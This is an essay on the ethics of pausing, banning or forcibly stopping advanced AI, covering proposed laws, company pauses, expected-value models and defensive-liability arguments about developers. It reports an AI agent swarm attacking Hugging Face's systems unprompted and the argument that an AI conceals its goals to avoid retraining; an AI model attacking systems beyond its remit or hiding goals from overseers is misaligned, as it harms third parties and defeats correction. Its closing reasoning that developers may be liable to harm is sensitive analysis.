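# The ethics of extreme measures to halt or slow advanced AI

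## What counts as an extreme measure, and who proposes one?

Some researchers, politicians and campaigners believe that artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. Their proposals for stopping it range from a company delaying its next system to a government bombing a data centre. The debate over these proposals is partly about AI policy and partly about an older question in ethics, which is what people may do to one another to avert a disaster. It became an active political issue in 2026, when two members of the US Congress introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence and two leading AI companies paused some of their work.

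Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, means a system that surpasses human cognition in every domain, whereas the bill in Congress would also cover any system able to destroy or disempower humanity, even if it is poor at other things. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. This would include a world in which people survive but can never again choose their own course.

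A halt is any stop to the development of more capable general AI. A pause is a halt meant to be temporary, and a ban is a halt with no set end. Most proposals for either rely on measuring compute, the processing power that developers use to train or run AI, because it is easier to measure than intelligence. The bill in Congress sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic). A chip that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 317 years to reach that threshold, and 10,000 such chips would need about twelve days. Regulators like the measure because training at this scale takes far more hardware than someone could run at home. However, the size of a training run is only a rough guide to how dangerous the resulting AI is.

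The argument that advanced AI is dangerous starts with how it is made. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so the goals it ends up with may differ from the ones they wanted. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya 2026) argues that a system whose goals extend into the future has an incentive to conceal them, because retraining would overwrite them. Developers can find and repair the fault while the system is weaker than they are, but they may get no second attempt once it greatly exceeds them at planning, persuasion and hacking. That point could arrive quickly if AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. People disagree about how likely all this is. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, describes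 the outcome as close to certain for anything built with methods like today's. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks careful developers can make the risks very small.

### The measures, and what makes one extreme

An extreme measure is one that people would normally rule out because it involves coercion, causes harm, takes away liberty or can't be undone. Coercion means making people comply by force or the threat of a penalty.

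A voluntary pause, in which a company stops its own work, involves no coercion. A statutory limit does, since a legislature sets a ceiling and courts punish those who exceed it. Under a treaty with inspections, states bind one another and let inspectors into their data centres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, has drafted such a treaty. A research ban applies at an earlier stage and forbids the study of certain methods, even on a small scale. Mass surveillance would mean watching chip sales, data centres and perhaps private communications for signs of a hidden project. Military force includes the airstrikes on rogue data centres that Yudkowsky has said states should be willing to carry out. Private sabotage or violence includes the April 2026 attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Ideological change is a different kind of measure, a deliberate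 shift in what a society values, for instance by turning it against AI or against technical progress in general.

These measures partly depend on one another. A treaty needs some surveillance, because otherwise nobody can check whether its parties comply. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that governments could allow more AI activities if they had better means of verification, because they could tell the harmless ones from the rest. Someone who wants a narrow ban may therefore have to accept more inspection.

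Five features do most of the work in making a measure extreme:

- how much force it uses;
- who bears that force, whether the builders of dangerous systems or bystanders;
- whether it is lawful;
- how long it lasts;
- whether anyone can reverse it.

Two cases from late 2026 show how they apply. Anthropic delayed its next model, and the Japanese outlet Mynavi News reported the terms of the delay in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, and its terms appear in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

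| Feature | Anthropic's delay | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Force used | None | Fines, forfeiture of assets, up to 20 years in prison for some reckless breaches |
| Who bears it | The company, its investors and its customers | Every US developer above the compute line, their staff, and people waiting for unreleased systems |
| Lawful? | Yes, under existing law | Only if Congress passes it; both versions are in committee |
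| How long | At least six weeks, from November to January 2027 | A pause until a new federal department has staff and safety rules; a ban on superintelligence with no end date |
| Reversible? | Anthropic can resume when it likes | A later Congress can repeal it, but cannot give back years in prison |

The bill is clearly the more extreme of the two, although on the last row it is milder than the word "permanent" suggests. Unlike the killing of a researcher, a permanent law can be undone, because a legislature can repeal it.

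A measure can rank high on one of these features and low on another. Ideological change may involve no force or lawbreaking and still last for generations, because the people who would have to reverse it no longer see why they should. Sabotage might delay a company by only a few weeks, yet it is a crime against people who had no hearing or appeal. A measure can also be severe without seeming extreme. Governments forbid private companies to enrich uranium without oversight, and hardly anybody objects. Whether a prison sentence for training an AI model belongs in the same class depends on how dangerous the model is, which the two sides dispute.

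### Results, rules and two kinds of value

The five features describe a measure but don't settle whether anyone may use it. That takes a moral view, and moral views differ on whether there are moral constraints, which are rules against treating people in certain ways even when doing so would bring about more good. Suppose a teacher can end a run of thefts at her school by punishing a pupil whom everyone suspects and only she knows to be innocent. If only results matter, she has to weigh the pupil's misery and the chance that the truth comes out against the relief of several hundred others, and she might conclude that she should punish the pupil. Someone who accepts moral constraints thinks she must not, even if punishment would produce better results.

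Whether people favour extreme measures does not depend simply on whether they judge by results or believe in constraints. People who judge by results may reject a ban because they expect it to fail, or to hand the technology to someone worse. Those who believe in constraints may accept one, on the ground that a law wrongs nobody if it gives fair warning and punishes only those who break it.

The other distinction, between instrumental and intrinsic value, affects what would be lost in a halt. A train ticket has instrumental value because it gets you somewhere, and it is worthless after the journey. Most people think friendship has intrinsic value, meaning that it is worth having for its own sake, even if it never brings them a favour. Arguments about legal personhood involve a similar contrast. Chesterman explains that convenience is one reason for treating corporations as legal persons,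 while another kind of argument for personhood appeals to the moral worth of the being in question. If scientific knowledge is only instrumentally valuable, the loss from a ban is whatever cures and comforts it delays, but if knowledge is also intrinsically valuable, something is lost even when every cure arrives by another route.

### Who asks for what

The broadest call for a prohibition is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, dated 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and there is "strong public buy-in". Public buy-in is a matter of consent rather than results, so even a superintelligence that every expert thought safe would stay forbidden if the public did not want it. Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton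 signed the statement, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and more than 71,000 people have added their names. The organisers' own polling, which the blogger thezvi cites in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, found that 64% agreed with the statement and 5% favoured the status quo. A campaign's own polling deserves some caution, but the gap is wide. The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition holds, or how to enforce the ban.

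The bill from Sanders and Casar provides for enforcement but sets no conditions for lifting its ban on superintelligence. The accompanying pause would stop the training, modification and fine-tuning of systems well short of superintelligence. Some of the support comes from inside the industry. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who considers existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

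Far more AI employees have signed a milder request. "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, had 1,134 signatures from staff of the leading AI companies that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They worried that capabilities might advance faster than understanding at a time when no company could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies'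 position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

By September Amodei wanted the slowdown itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company with access like an employee's, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that proves possible. He says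 explicitly that pacing does not mean halting. He also thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He argues that now even an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

The companies have since paused some of their own work. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models while it worked on safety and security, and Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cites the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Anthropic's six-week delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November, covers the main training run of its next model, while smaller research continues. Anthropic is also testing a rule that it must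 wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost and a weak source, adds that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models. The firms can end these short pauses at will. Governments have also intervened. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls.

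Amodei proposes legislation that would set a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, instead of Anthropic's 14, and let the authorities block training or release when a model falls short of safety standards. He and Sanders therefore agree that the state may use the law to stop a training run, but they differ on whether this should be the exception or the rule. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, is closer to Amodei's position. It proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could change as safeguards improve.

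Others reject even this much. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins". Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. Alberto also reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development. Each government suspects that slowing down would favour the other. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects for a different reason. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei takes great care over aligning machines but ignores the problem of aligning the officials who would control them.

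The politics may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a more serious attempt at legislation but thinks the White House may not welcome it. Sanders intends to reintroduce his bill then, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

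In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party. This is a good question because such a pause would remove the worry about rivals, and Amodei's case against it would then rest on how much good AI will do and how safely anyone can build it.

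## How much would a halt have to achieve to be worth its cost?

Even if every company and government agreed to stop, about 170,000 people would still die each day, many of them from diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured. A halt has to make up for those deaths by lowering the chance of an existential catastrophe. How much it must lower that chance depends mainly on whether we count people who don't exist yet, which changes the answer by a factor of millions.

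### If future people count

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known answer in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste". He starts from the total view, on which an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, no matter who has it or when they live. On this view, delay looks extremely bad, because stars are already radiating energy into empty space, and a civilisation that had reached them could use it to support an enormous number of good lives. Bostrom estimates that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses about a hundred trillion possible human lives. This is his conservative figure, which leaves out digital minds.

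One might conclude that technology should advance as fast as possible. Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because the usable future lasts for billions of years. A delay removes a thin slice from the start of it, whereas extinction removes everything. Suppose the future lasts a billion years and each year is worth the same. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point then saves, on average, 1% of the future, which is ten million years of it. So a one-point cut is worth a delay of about ten million years, and a one-year halt needs to cut the risk by only a ten-millionth of a percentage point. (Whether anyone should act on tiny probabilities of vast stakes is a separate dispute.)

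*Astronomical waste*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that writers often use the phrase for the value lost by never expanding into space, although Bostrom meant the value lost by expanding late. The newer usage turns the phrase from a reason to hurry into a reason to wait.

Waiting is also dangerous, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that a safe superintelligence might have prevented could end civilisation during the halt. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs this background danger against the danger of the launch itself. In his model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch grows each year by a larger percentage than the annual background risk. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and a launch today would go wrong with a probability of 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it brings that 20%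 below about 19.9%. That improvement is small, but it is roughly a million times as large as the bare calculation required.

### If only people alive today count

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) repeated the calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counting only people who already exist. He thinks humanity is like a patient with advanced heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the popular comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette stays alive.

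In his first model, the choice is between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, that average would rise to about 1,400 years. In that case, launching increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

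Most people who want a halt would like to wait rather than give up superintelligence forever, so it is more useful to ask what a year of waiting has to achieve. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's population. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end all those deaths, but launching one now has a 20% chance of killing everyone. If the launch happens now, each person alive has an 80% chance of reaching the safe world. If it happens in a year, only 99.24% of them will still be alive. If p is the risk a year from now, the delay helps them only if 0.9924 × (1 − p) is greater than 0.80. That requires p to be below about 19.4%, so a year's halt must reduce the risk by about 0.6 percentage points.

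The longer the halt, the more it would have to reduce the risk. A ten-year halt would have to bring the risk below about 13.7%. After about 29 years, a fifth of the people now alive would have died, and no improvement in safety could make up for that, because even a perfectly safe launch would save no more of them than a launch today. In practice the limit would come sooner, because today's population is ageing. On these assumptions, a permanent ban would be bad for people alive today even if it removed the danger completely.

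The result depends a good deal on the assumptions. If superintelligence could prevent only half the deaths, half as many lives would be lost for each year of waiting, and the risk would have to fall only to about 19.7%. If the halt did nothing to lower the risk, perhaps because nobody used the time for safety research, about 50 million lives a year would be lost in expectation without any benefit. If future people count as well, the 62 million deaths still matter, but they are such a small part of the total that almost any reduction in risk outweighs them.

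Bostrom goes on to ask how long the wait should be, given the present risk and the speed at which safety research reduces it. These are some of his results, for people who value every year of life equally:

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its level | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
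| 10% of its level | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% of its level | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

A long wait makes sense only when the risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. This is because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

In the middle case, where the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait depends heavily on the assumptions. It is 8.1 months in the basic model and 2.6 years for people who discount the future at 3% a year. If those people also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, they should launch immediately. If, in addition, they attach less and less value to each extra year of life, they should wait 1.1 years.

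The assumed death rate affects the result more than any of these variations. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 1-in-40 risk of death, or 2.5% a year. The actual rate is 0.76%, because most people alive are young and will die later. Putting 0.76% into his formula raises the best wait in the middle case from 8.1 months to about eleven years. The true best wait is shorter, since the death rate among people now alive will climb as they age, but it is probably much closer to a decade than to eight months. Short halts therefore harm existing people less than his table suggests.

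Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building advanced AI quickly and then slowing down before fully deploying it. He expects researchers to learn most about safety once they can test the finished system under controlled conditions, so a few months at that stage may do more for safety than years beforehand. Amodei's complaint that a pause in 2023 would have come too early rests on the same idea. If they are right, a halt today would use up people's patience and lead to some deaths at a time when delay helps safety research least.

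The advice doesn't suit everyone equally. An 85-year-old has little to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, while a healthy teenager can wait for better odds. Bostrom adds that anyone who gives priority to the worst off should want a shorter delay, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least time and the most to gain. In 2021, Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he worried that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

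### What the surgery comparison leaves out

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that a patient decides about his own operation, whereas Bostrom proposes to operate on everybody and doesn't discuss consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a prohibition, but he thinks the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable condition. This condition resembles the demand for public buy-in in the Future of Life Institute's statement, and it could justify a halt even when the life-expectancy figures favour a launch.

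Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He offers no survey, but the guess is plausible. Bostrom concedes that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years.

A footnote in Bostrom's paper allows readers to treat the risk as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. One critic therefore imagines a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. This would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42 (3% of 1,400), so by that standard the launch is an improvement. But hardly anybody would accept it. People evidently care how benefits and deaths are distributed, and many would regard the launch as mass murder whatever it did to the average.

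The calculation also omits future generations. In the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader imagines that everyone in the world becomes infertile but lives happily to the end. If only the wellbeing of existing people matters, nothing has gone wrong, yet any elected politician would call it a catastrophe. The same reader cites nuclear waste and climate policy as evidence that governments plan for people not yet born. Bostrom replies that governments spend far more on the living and often leave debts to later generations. Both can be right, because a government may care less about future people than about living ones and still care enough to refuse a 20% chance that there will be no future generations.

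Bostrom defends *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a study of one element that a more plausible view might contain, and says that studying such elements separately makes sense if ethics is complicated. This is a fair defence of the exercise but a weaker one of his conclusion, where he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only if future people don't count.

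### How much good would AI do, and how soon?

The calculations so far assume that superintelligence would quickly save a huge number of lives. The journalist Kelsey Piper argues for that assumption even though she favours slowing down. A critic of a proposed moratorium had asked what its supporters would tell people with terminal illnesses, and Piper agrees that those people deserve an answer. She says that five million families bury a child under five each year, and that hundreds of millions of AI researchers could take over problems that tens of thousands of biomedical researchers are working on now. She argues that anyone who thinks people might cure cancer by 2200 should expect a good chance of a cure within years of the arrival of AI that can do the research.

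Piper's grandparents are in their nineties, and hastening advanced AI might be their best hope of living much longer. She still wants to go slowly, because nobody could recover from the catastrophe she fears. Her case for a halt is more credible than one from people who dismiss AI as a toy, because she acknowledges nearly everything that would be lost by delay.

Some of her readers think she concedes too much, because more researchers would not remove every bottleneck. Scientists designed a Covid vaccine quickly, but trials, manufacturing and distribution took much longer. Others point out that millions of people die of curable diseases because they can't pay for the cures, and cleverer researchers would not change that. The reply to the first point is that even if trials took a decade, the cancer cure would still arrive more than a century sooner. I find no equally good reply to the second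 point in this exchange, and it is the better reason for using the half-the-deaths version of the calculation.

A halt might also preserve some of AI's benefits, since governments could in principle exempt specialised medical systems. The exemption may be hard to define, since an AI that designs viruses for gene therapy could also help someone design a weapon. But if narrower tools or ordinary medicine substantially slowed ageing, far fewer people would die while waiting. Bostrom gives the example of people being confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Fifty years of safety research would then expose people now alive to no more risk of death than they would face in under ten years at present death rates. Such a breakthrough could overturn his case for short delays, but he does not estimate how likely it is.

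In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, the benefits of AI come as wealth. A planner chooses how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same small risk of extinction every year. The best time to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

How long a planner should run a risky AI depends heavily on how much people would benefit from being richer, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people at first value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the planner should run the AI for 40 years. By then people are about 55 times richer, and the chance that extinction has happened along the way is 33%. Now suppose that growth and yearly risk stay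 the same, but extra consumption loses its value faster, so that even limitless wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is today. The planner should then stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of a little over 4%.

Longer lives don't lose their value in the same way, and extinction and disease both take life from people, so a planner can weigh one directly against the other. Bostrom, summarizing Jones's work, notes that the planner tolerates far more risk once AI also lowers death rates. So even if two people estimate the same risk, the one who expects AI mainly to make goods cheaper has reason to stop early, while the one who expects it to end ageing has reason to continue.

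### Would the future be lost if AI replaced us?

"Astronomical Waste" treats extinction as the end of nearly all future value. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks this holds for asteroids but not for AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilisation, but AI systems that killed or disempowered humanity could build one, spread through the galaxy and perhaps live good lives. A utilitarian who counts everyone's wellbeing equally has no reason to prefer biological minds to artificial ones. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on the non-utilitarian assumption that the survival of the human species matters for its own sake.

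He still thinks extinction would be terrible for the people it killed. But they also stand to gain from AI medicine, so they have reasons both to delay AI and to accelerate it. He thinks delay is rational for them if the risk of extinction is very high, for instance above 50%, and acceleration is more sensible if it is below about 15%.

Critics have replied that AI systems may not be conscious, in which case a galaxy full of them would contain no wellbeing, and that systems with alien goals would fill the universe with things nobody should want. Barnett answers that an AI civilisation might be worth much less than a human one or much more, and he asks whose values the critics have in mind when they call it worse "by our lights". Some critics concede that they do value humanity's continuation over that of its killers.

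Barnett has found a gap in the standard argument, but uncertainty alone doesn't establish his conclusion. Suppose an AI civilisation would on average be worth half as much as a human one. A one-point cut in the risk of a takeover would then be worth about five million years of delay instead of ten million, and every halt that anyone has proposed would still easily be worth the delay. Even if the AI civilisation were worth 99% as much, the figure would be 100,000 years. His conclusion holds only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in expected value, or if the AI one is better. He gives reasons not to assume that the AI future is worse, but they don't show that it is as good.

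The philosopher Émile Torres has sorted views about extinction by AI into three groups, using a distinction between going extinct (the event) and being extinct (the state that follows).

On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early death it brings to those who go through it. If humanity ended because everyone freely chose not to have children, that would not be bad. Torres holds a qualified version of this view and is sceptical that AI will cause extinction, but stresses that the violent deaths of more than eight billion people would be almost impossible to grasp. People who hold equivalence views should judge a halt by roughly the calculation that counts only existing people. They have strong reason to support a halt that substantially reduces the danger, but no reason to accept decades of preventable deaths for the sake of people who may never exist.

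On further-loss views, extinction is itself a loss in addition to the deaths, and often a far greater one. People who hold these views cite the happiness of future generations, art, unfinished science and the disappearance of the only known beings who can act for moral reasons. They should accept a long halt for a small reduction in risk. Some of them, however, count artificial descendants with comparable moral status as part of humanity. By that definition, an AI takeover might be a mass killing but not human extinction, and they would then have to answer Barnett.

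Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, for instance because life contains so much suffering or because people do so much damage to other species. Nearly all of them reject killing, so they need not favor racing ahead to build advanced AI. David Benatar, the best-known living example, would permit extinction only through people choosing not to have children. A pro-extinctionist like him can support a halt to prevent a massacre, while seeing no value in the long human future it would preserve.

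### A halt that never ends

Concern for the far future can also count against a halt. Some longtermists, who consider the effect of present actions on the far future a moral priority, argue that never building advanced AI would be a catastrophe comparable to extinction. They doubt that unaided humans could settle other stars or protect themselves indefinitely from supervolcanoes and asteroids. Humanity might survive on Earth for another 100,000 years at today's standard of living and then die out. These longtermists consider that hardly better than dying out this century, because humanity would still have achieved only a tiny fraction of what was possible.

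The argument works only if AI is practically indispensable. Its supporters assert this more than they show it, since nobody knows what people could achieve in 100,000 years. The argument also applies only to a lasting halt, because a society can reverse a halt but not its own extinction. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Bostrom reports that they would first like to create genetically enhanced geniuses to manage the transition.

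On the total view, the main danger is that a temporary halt accidentally becomes permanent, and even a small chance of this matters. Suppose again that the risk is 20%, and that a pause has a 1% chance of becoming a permanent ban. The pause would have to bring the risk below about 19.2% just to compensate for that chance, which is a larger reduction than a one-year delay would need to achieve to benefit existing people. Total utilitarians can therefore accept an extremely long halt if they are sure it will end, but they may have to reject even one planned to be short if they aren't.

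Bostrom suggests that a pause could become permanent if leaders postponed the launch each time its date arrived, much as people who resolve to swim often balk at the edge of cold water. He also warns that a pause could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Research might move to less scrupulous countries or into the military, or chips might keep improving, so that AI capabilities jumped suddenly when the pause ended. He therefore thinks well of a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions, since that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A worldwide ban would do more to keep research from relocating, but it would be harder to end.

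### The disputed numbers

Estimates of the risk vary widely. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at about 10%, while Yudkowsky has put the chance of annihilation above 95%. The two are not strictly comparable, because Ord's figure covers everything that may happen in the period, including attempts to make AI safer, while Yudkowsky's assumes that someone builds superintelligence with something like present methods. Deciding whether to halt requires the second kind of estimate, the chance of disaster if the launch goes ahead now.

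For people alive today, the same assumptions as before, with all deaths ended by a safe launch, give these break-even points for a one-year halt:

| Risk if the launch happens now | Risk must fall below | Share of the risk that a year must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3% | 15% |
| 10% | 9.3% | 7% |
| 20% | 19.4% | 3% |
| 50% | 49.6% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 94.96% | 0.04% |

Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky should support a year's halt if it does any measurable good. To support it, an optimist who puts the risk at 5% has to believe that a year of research would remove about a seventh of that risk. On the total view, the size of the risk hardly matters, and the dispute is over whether a halt would lower the risk or raise it in one of the ways Bostrom describes.

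The last column may be the harder one to fill in. People at least debate the size of the risk, but there is little evidence on how fast a halt would reduce it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could reduce it greatly, while pessimists who see no promising line of research may expect almost nothing from it. Testing would help in other ways, but it probably couldn't measure the reduction precisely enough. Bostrom models a series of safety tests on a finished system and assumes that they can identify clearly terrible systems but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. If real tests are no better, a government could halt AI for a year, test every system it had, and still not know whether the risk had fallen by the 0.6 percentage points needed to justify the wait.

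## Does a danger to everyone override the rules against coercing and harming people?

Even if a government can't measure what a halt achieves, it has to decide whether it may force people to obey one. People who favour force usually argue first that a ban on superintelligence overrides nobody's rights, because it protects eight billion people from being killed by someone else's project.

### Risk without consent

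The classic version of this argument is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), which lets a society coerce one of its members only "to prevent harm to others", and never merely for that person's own good. Yudkowsky's essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026) applies a similar idea, in which the reach of the harm determines who should decide about a product. If the product endangers only customers who know the risks, he would normally leave the matter to them and the seller. If it can kill people standing nearby, as cigarette smoke can, different cities and countries can try different laws. He thinks a product that can kill people on the other side of the planet calls for treaties, and that superintelligence is such a product.

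Mill's principle permits less coercion than this suggests, because he did not think that harm to others always justifies interference. Someone who wins a job harms the other applicants, for example, but nobody should stop her. His discussion of poisons is closer to the case of AI. He would let the state ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder, but because it has innocent uses, he preferred to make sellers record who bought it and why. General AI also has innocent uses, so the same reasoning favours registers and inspections over prohibition. The exception would be AI that nobody can use safely, and supporters of a ban believe this category includes superintelligence built with present methods.

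They also object that a bus driver in Peru never agreed to let a company in California take a 1% risk with her life. But a rule against imposing any risk without consent would forbid far too much, including driving. Most of us accept driving even though no motorist has the consent of every pedestrian and road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, by the World Health Organization's count.

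Launching an AI system with a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people would cause 80 million deaths in expectation, about as many as traffic causes in 67 years. It would also lack most of the conditions that make driving acceptable. Drivers and pedestrians are largely the same people, so each imposes on others roughly the risk he accepts from them. Legislatures that answer to them set speed limits, and insurers compensate the injured. With AI, a few thousand developers impose the risk on everyone else, most of whom live in countries whose parliaments have no say, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

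Developers can reply that they face the same danger as everyone else, and that everyone would share the cures. That makes a launch more like driving than like dumping poison in a river. But few people think the benefits of driving entitle motorists to set their own speed limits, which suggests that shared benefits don't entitle developers to decide for themselves how much risk to impose on others.

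A more troubling reply is that a halt also imposes deaths without consent, since the patients AI would have cured never agreed to wait. Many philosophers answer that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) contrasts holding a baby's head under water with walking past a baby lying face down in a puddle. Both are appalling, but only the first is a killing. If a halt only allows diseases to continue, it may be easier to justify than launching an AI that kills people.

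However, a ban also stops other people from helping. On one account in the encyclopedia, removing a patient's defence against death counts as allowing the death, rather than causing it, only under narrow conditions, such as when medical staff disconnect a machine they supplied. A government that outlaws a cure did not supply it, so the ban looks closer to doing harm. On the other hand, a police officer who stops an ambulance from driving through a crowd has not killed the patient inside, who had no right to a rescue that would harm the crowd. Whether a ban wrongs the sick therefore depends on whether the launch would wrong everybody else, which again involves the size of the risk and the lack of consent.

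*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay from the blog Hands and Cities, challenges the distinction between doing and allowing because it doesn't matter to potential victims in the right way. Someone who dies of cancer during a halt is as dead as someone killed by an AI. If the essay is right, the deaths on both sides count equally, and the comparison depends on how much a halt reduces the risk. If it is wrong, a ban has some moral advantage over a launch, but because a ban actively blocks a rescue, that advantage is smaller than its supporters may expect.

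### Defensive force against developers

The argument so far supports public rules with penalties, but harming people directly to stop their work needs a different justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) begins with a jealous man trying to kill a rival, who can save himself only by throwing a grenade at his attacker. Nearly everyone except strict pacifists would let him throw it. The usual explanation is defensive liability, which means that the attacker has lost, through his own conduct, the right not to be harmed in someone's defence. A bystander still has that right, so anyone who harmed her would have to show that it was the lesser evil by a wide margin.

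Few AI researchers mean any harm, but malice may not be necessary for liability. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, Jeff McMahan discusses a resident who attacks a harmless stranger at his door, reasonably but falsely believing that the man is an escaped murderer. McMahan concludes that the resident makes himself liable to be killed. He also discusses a case in which a villain pushes a man off a cliff towards someone who can't move out of the way and can survive only by killing the falling man. Most people would permit this too, although the falling man has done nothing. *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing* (Otsuka, 2013) sets out a view that separates the two cases, on which people are liable if they are morally responsible for a threat, even if they are not to blame for it, but not otherwise.

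A researcher who knows the warnings and works on advanced AI anyway is more like the resident than the falling man. She may be most like a careful driver whose well-maintained car suddenly skids towards a child. The driver wasn't reckless, but she chose to put other people at a small risk, so it seems fairer for her to be harmed than the child. By this reasoning, many AI developers could be liable to some degree of coercion or harm.

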